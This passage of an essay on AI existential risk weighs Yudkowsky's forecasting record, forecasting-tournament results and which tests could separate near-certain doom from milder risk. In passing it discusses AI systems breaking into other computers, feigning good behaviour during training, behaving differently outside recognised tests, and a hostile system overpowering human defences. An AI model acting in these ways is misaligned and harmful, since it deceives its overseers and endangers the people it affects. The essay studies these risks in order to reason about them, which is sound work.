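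A believer could object that 7% is far too low, because Yudkowsky's method gives an answer above 95%. But a reader who thinks S is nearly certain if the method is reliable, and still starts at about 4%, must have strongly doubted the method. Suppose she gave it a 4% chance of being reliable, with S at 95% if it is and 0.2% if it isn't. The same success then raises her probability that the method is reliable to 7.7%, and her probability of S to about 7.5%. This is a larger gain, but she would still think S very unlikely.

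Failures count by the same arithmetic. A failed prediction that was half as likely from a reliable method as from an unreliable one would cancel the success completely. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, collected several of Yudkowsky's:

- At least until 1999, he expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result.
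- In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team setting off the intelligence explosion from a basement, with very little computing power.

Garfinkel says that he picked Yudkowsky's bad predictions and that a full review would make a better impression. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first one, and he later disavowed all his work from before 2003. Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, a project to teach a computer common sense by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

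Some of the early writers' warnings have held up much better, including Omohundro's about machines that break into other computers and Yudkowsky's about training that instils the wrong habits. The Hugging Face attack fits both. These successes count for more because the writers made their predictions in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a popular but disputed rule that a fact doesn't support a theory if someone shaped the theory to fit it. Under that rule, Omohundro's supporters can count the break-ins as evidence, but if they explain only afterwards why agents sacrificed their own chances to help the group, they can't count those sacrifices.

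A commenter on Garfinkel's post thought he had been much too harsh on Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that most people have no failed predictions about AI because they never made any bold ones, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone with new ideas. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought his record should make people take his ideas seriously, and that this mattered more than the exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without deserving special trust on numbers. He thought his readers had already accepted that AI risk was worth taking seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

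Garfinkel has the stronger case on whether W supports S. The early writers' successes mostly concern the kind of danger, namely that AI would become powerful and that its goals might not be what developers intended. This is close to W. Their failures mostly concern speed, suddenness and certainty, which are the main points on which near-certain doom goes beyond W. Their record is therefore better evidence about which dangers to investigate than about how likely those dangers are to kill everyone.

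Forecasting tournaments provide a broader test of whether people with accurate records are the ones to trust about existential risk. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about AI, nuclear weapons and other threats. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not change either group's views much. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the 38 questions with known answers and found no significant correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk.

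Those results don't favour the optimists either, because both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. They have an excellent record on other subjects, but these misses are a reason not to rely too heavily on their low estimates of extinction risk. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, which may show whether people who are accurate over longer periods have different views about extinction.

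### Evidence that would bear on near-certain doom

To raise S relative to a milder risk, evidence has to be more likely if S is true than if W is true without S. For example, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifted in a way Newton's theory of gravity didn't explain, and Einstein's theory got the shift right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the textbook case of known facts supporting a new theory. Even a thousand more observations that both theories predicted would have done less to support Einstein's over Newton's. The Mercury evidence also counts against Popper's second example, in which he said that the evidence available by 1917 fitted both theories equally well, so that only prior belief could decide between them.

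A comparable test for near-certain doom would check whether safety fixes keep working as systems become more capable. Researchers could correct a known bad habit in a weak model, apply the same method to much stronger models, and look for the habit in situations that the models don't recognize as tests. Yudkowsky expects such fixes to break. People who put the risk at a few per cent mostly expect developers to keep finding and repairing the faults. If, again as an illustration, a serious failure is 80% likely under S and 20% likely otherwise, one failure raises the probability of S from 4% to 14%, while a working fix lowers it to 1%. Under screening off, no number of endorsements could raise it as high as 14%.

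Other evidence would concern particular steps in the argument. The case for S would be stronger if tests found instrumental convergence in models with varied goals and training. A reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings would show whether its good behaviour was a pretence. Measurements of how fast AI research speeds up as it becomes automated would show how much time people are likely to have to fix problems.

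S also requires a hostile system to win and to leave nobody alive, and evidence about training can't settle either point. Exercises that set capable models against the defences of laboratories, power grids and DNA-synthesis companies could show whether attackers gain on defenders with each generation of models. None of these tests can reproduce the first encounter with a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky would say that success against weaker systems proves little about it. His objection limits how much either good or bad results should change confidence in S, since failures in weaker systems may not carry over either. The most useful evidence would therefore be a trend across several generations, showing whether faults become rarer and easier to repair as models improve, or more frequent and better hidden.
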